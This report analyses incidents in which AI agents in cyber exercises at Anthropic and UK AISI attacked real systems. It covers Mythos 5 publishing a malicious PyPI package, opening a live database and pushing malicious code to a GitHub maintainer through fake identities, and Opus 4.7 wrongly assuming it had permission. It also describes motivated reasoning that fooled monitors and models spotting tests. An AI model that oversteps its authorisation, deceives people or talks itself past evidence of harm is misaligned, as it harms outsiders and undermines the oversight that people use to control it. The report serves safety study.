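| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outsider's machine after accidentally cutting off its own target | Took the machine for part of the exercise, and tried eight times to abandon the task |

Fifteen outside machines installed the package from Mythos 5. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them. One machine exposed its credentials, and the model used them to open the company's live database.

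In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation in their reasoning. In September, it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have inferred a model's beliefs from its stated beliefs. It now names two problems. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. In recklessness, a model keeps working on its task even when this could cause harm.

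### What the models could see

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. It wrote that a sign-up check on PyPI "smells like the REAL internet". One step later, it wrote that uploading malicious code to the real PyPI would be wrong, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated the scanners as scripted parts of the exercise.

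Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could interpret such signs by showing each piece of tool output from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier record. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly judged only 1% to be real, attributed 72% to the simulation and left the question open for the rest. The gap was smaller for the internal research model, which read 31% of the evidence as real while it was considering the question, compared with 66% when a fresh copy saw each piece alone.

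The comparison shows that the models had the necessary knowledge, but it isn't quite fair to them. A fresh copy had not read the instructions, which said that there was no internet access. An agent that trusts its instructions should discount the first few signs to the contrary. It should not discount them for ever, though. Suppose that it starts out 99% sure of a simulation and then sees ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet (invented figures). The probability that the internet is real is then

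(0.01 × 2¹⁰) / (0.01 × 2¹⁰ + 0.99) ≈ 91%.

Mythos 5 moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers shortly after it had settled on the PyPI plan, about 15% by step 250, and close to zero by the time it published the package. The figure jumped back to about 40% after the software condensed the record for the second time, so the model's view of its situation also depended on what happened to remain in its notes.

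### What stopped the models and what did not

Anthropic then edited the records and let the models continue from chosen points. The edits either made the target look more real or made it clearer that the model had no permission to attack it.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real | It said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted outside the exercise just as often (about 45%) |
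| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the machine is on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
| Research model | Its own reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | It stopped in every replay, up from 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is years old | It still engaged with the company's site in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
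| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | It engaged with the site in 23% of replays, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | It never engaged with the site |

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but was wrong about having permission, so better evidence that the company existed made no difference. When asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that it did not. It could evidently have worked this out unprompted, but it raised ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays.

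The research model's decision to stop looks like luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. Part of the problem was that it had no approved way to give up. When Anthropic added one to the instructions, the model used it in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had such a command, but a fault kept it from working.

Mythos 5 also obeyed a reminder about the limits of its task, but less often once it had taken further turns. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. The wording was the same in both cases, so the model had understood the rule but gave more weight to its own recent activity.

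### The incident at AISI

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident that took place from 25 to 28 July 2026, and covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, to measure the most that the models could do.

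In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, then used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

Unlike the agents at Anthropic, these agents had not been told that the internet was out of reach. They instead had to recognise that a particular programmer had nothing to do with the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", but the model still appears to have treated the programmers there as part of the scenario. An agent therefore needs to know where the exercise ends as well as whether the network is real, because a real network can contain an exercise.

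Faulty instructions may have encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, they prohibited access to the part of the range that the agent needed for the solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden part in seven of ten such runs. It might have guessed correctly that the ban was a mistake, but it had no authority to lift it. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, since AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs with correct instructions.

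In August, AISI could not tell to what extent the model had understood that it was acting against real people. AISI returned to the question in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

### Telling the model that the target is real

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments behind that follow-up. The researchers started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. At such points, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The original summary used the words "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so the researchers first replaced these with neutral wording. They then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

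Each model continued the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the tool output so that nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran 25 replays per model at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. This made 225 replays per model and 2,250 across the ten models in the main count. In 42% of these replays, the model carried on with the attack or prepared to. Separately, the researchers gave the models the same summaries and asked about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

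When asked, Mythos 5 began to say more than half the time that continuing would be out of scope and would harm a real person once it had about four clarifications. Its attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 clarifications it still attacked in all 25 replays. A model with a true attack rate below about 89% would have less than a 5% chance of attacking every time.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack, and the number of attacks fell from 25 to a still worrying 3. The clarifications had already given the model every reason to stop, and it could state that conclusion when asked, but it usually acted on it only when the summary ordered it to.

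Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 did not attack. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

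Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument made by the models about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence of a simulation that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 21%, it noted that the project matched the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 12%, it took the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation.

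In 34% of its answers, the agent argued that the exercise must have a reliable solution and that the maintainer must therefore be part of the exercise. This argument again relies on the closed-world assumption. The agent had only failed to find the intended route, which was not evidence that a stranger on GitHub was part of the exercise.

### Misreading a fact or disregarding it

A model that attacks a real person may have made an honest mistake about its situation, may have misread the situation in a way that suited the task, or may have understood it and attacked anyway. These explanations predict different results as the evidence that the target is real gets stronger.

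| Explanation | What the model says when asked | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Honest misreading | Its answers become correct | Attacks fall as the answers improve |
| Biased misreading | Its answers stay wrong for longer than the evidence allows, and the errors favour the task | Attacks fall once it accepts that the target is real |
| Disregard | Its answers become correct | Attacks continue at about the same rate |

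Honest misreading is a poor explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour. Its answers improved with the clarifications, but its behaviour did not. An honest reader would also make mistakes in both directions, whereas its bad arguments all erred in the same direction. The agents' early steps in the incidents at Anthropic are easier to excuse because their instructions contained a false statement.

The internal research model is the clearest case of biased misreading. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and favoured the answer that let it continue. When its reasoning started from the right answer, it always stopped, so its belief affected whether it continued.

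The AISI replays of Mythos 5 look most like disregard, but a model's answer to a direct question only shows what it can conclude, which may differ from what it relies on while it works. In the replays with 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model about the maintainer after each turn. The longer it worked, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. It may therefore have understood the summary at first and then reasoned its way to rejecting it, in which case both bias and disregard contributed.

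Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the attacking replays contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model that does not consider whether anyone is at risk has not reached a wrong conclusion, but the effect on the person it attacks is the same as if it had disregarded the risk.

Evidence from inside the model is weaker. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this result as inconclusive. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was private (27% versus 13%), so its ordinary answers may understate its doubts.

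The fake identities in the AISI incident don't show that the model knew its code reviewer was a real outsider. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The model clearly meant to mislead whoever reviewed its code, but it would also have had to mislead a reviewer who was part of an exercise.

### Why seeing better is not enough

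A simple rule shows why the distinction matters for the remedy. Let *q* be the probability that the agent gives to the target being real, *H* the harm to outsiders if it is, *V* the value of completing the task, and *w* the weight that the agent gives to harm to outsiders. It goes ahead if

*V* > *w* × *q* × *H*.

No model calculates this, but the rule separates how likely an agent thinks it is that the target is real (*q*) from how much weight it gives to harm (*w*). With invented values of *V* = 1 and *H* = 100, an agent that gives harm its full weight (*w* = 1) stops as soon as *q* exceeds 1%. An agent with *w* = 0.005 goes ahead even when it is certain that the target is real, because 0.005 × 1 × 100 is 0.5, which is less than *V*. Better perception would raise *q* to its correct value but would not change the second agent's decision.

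Under the rule, an agent also doesn't need to be sure that its target is real before it stops. In one of Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. With the values above, the expected harm is five times the value of the task, so a careful agent would have stopped while still thinking it was probably in a simulation. Asked why it was going ahead, Mythos 5 called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. When challenged in cases where it had admitted some chance of harm, it switched to claiming certainty 56% of the time and stopped or limited what it was doing only 7% of the time.

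Greater skill does not obviously help. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Claude models, which is one reason Järviniemi and colleagues call its reasoning "motivated". They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which had access, found no single cause. Biased reasoning did not increase during training with rewards, and more training on good conduct reduced it.

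Such reasoning can also mislead software that monitors an agent. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the PyPI incident, because they accepted the model's arguments that its environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### Newer models

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target, and tested whether models would attack someone unconnected with that target. Every run began with a summary of failed attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, which obstacle appeared most often in its reasoning.

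| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical difficulties |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical difficulties |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
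| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical difficulties |

GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more skilful model with the same attitude might have scored worse. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because it correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool output was fabricated.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's follow-up. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test.

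The rates also vary widely by scenario. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, far more often than in AISI's challenges, but only after stating, again correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A simulated test therefore can't easily show what a model would do if it believed its target was real. A model may also say it is in a simulation when it isn't. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models voiced suspicion of being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic from ordinary use.

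For tests of hacking skill, isolation removes most of the danger, whatever the model believes about the network. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and AISI no longer enables internet access by default. An authorised penetration test of a live network can't be isolated in this way, because the agent has to reach machines that real people depend on. The software around the agent can block addresses outside the agreed scope, but the agent still has to care about the people who use the machines within it.
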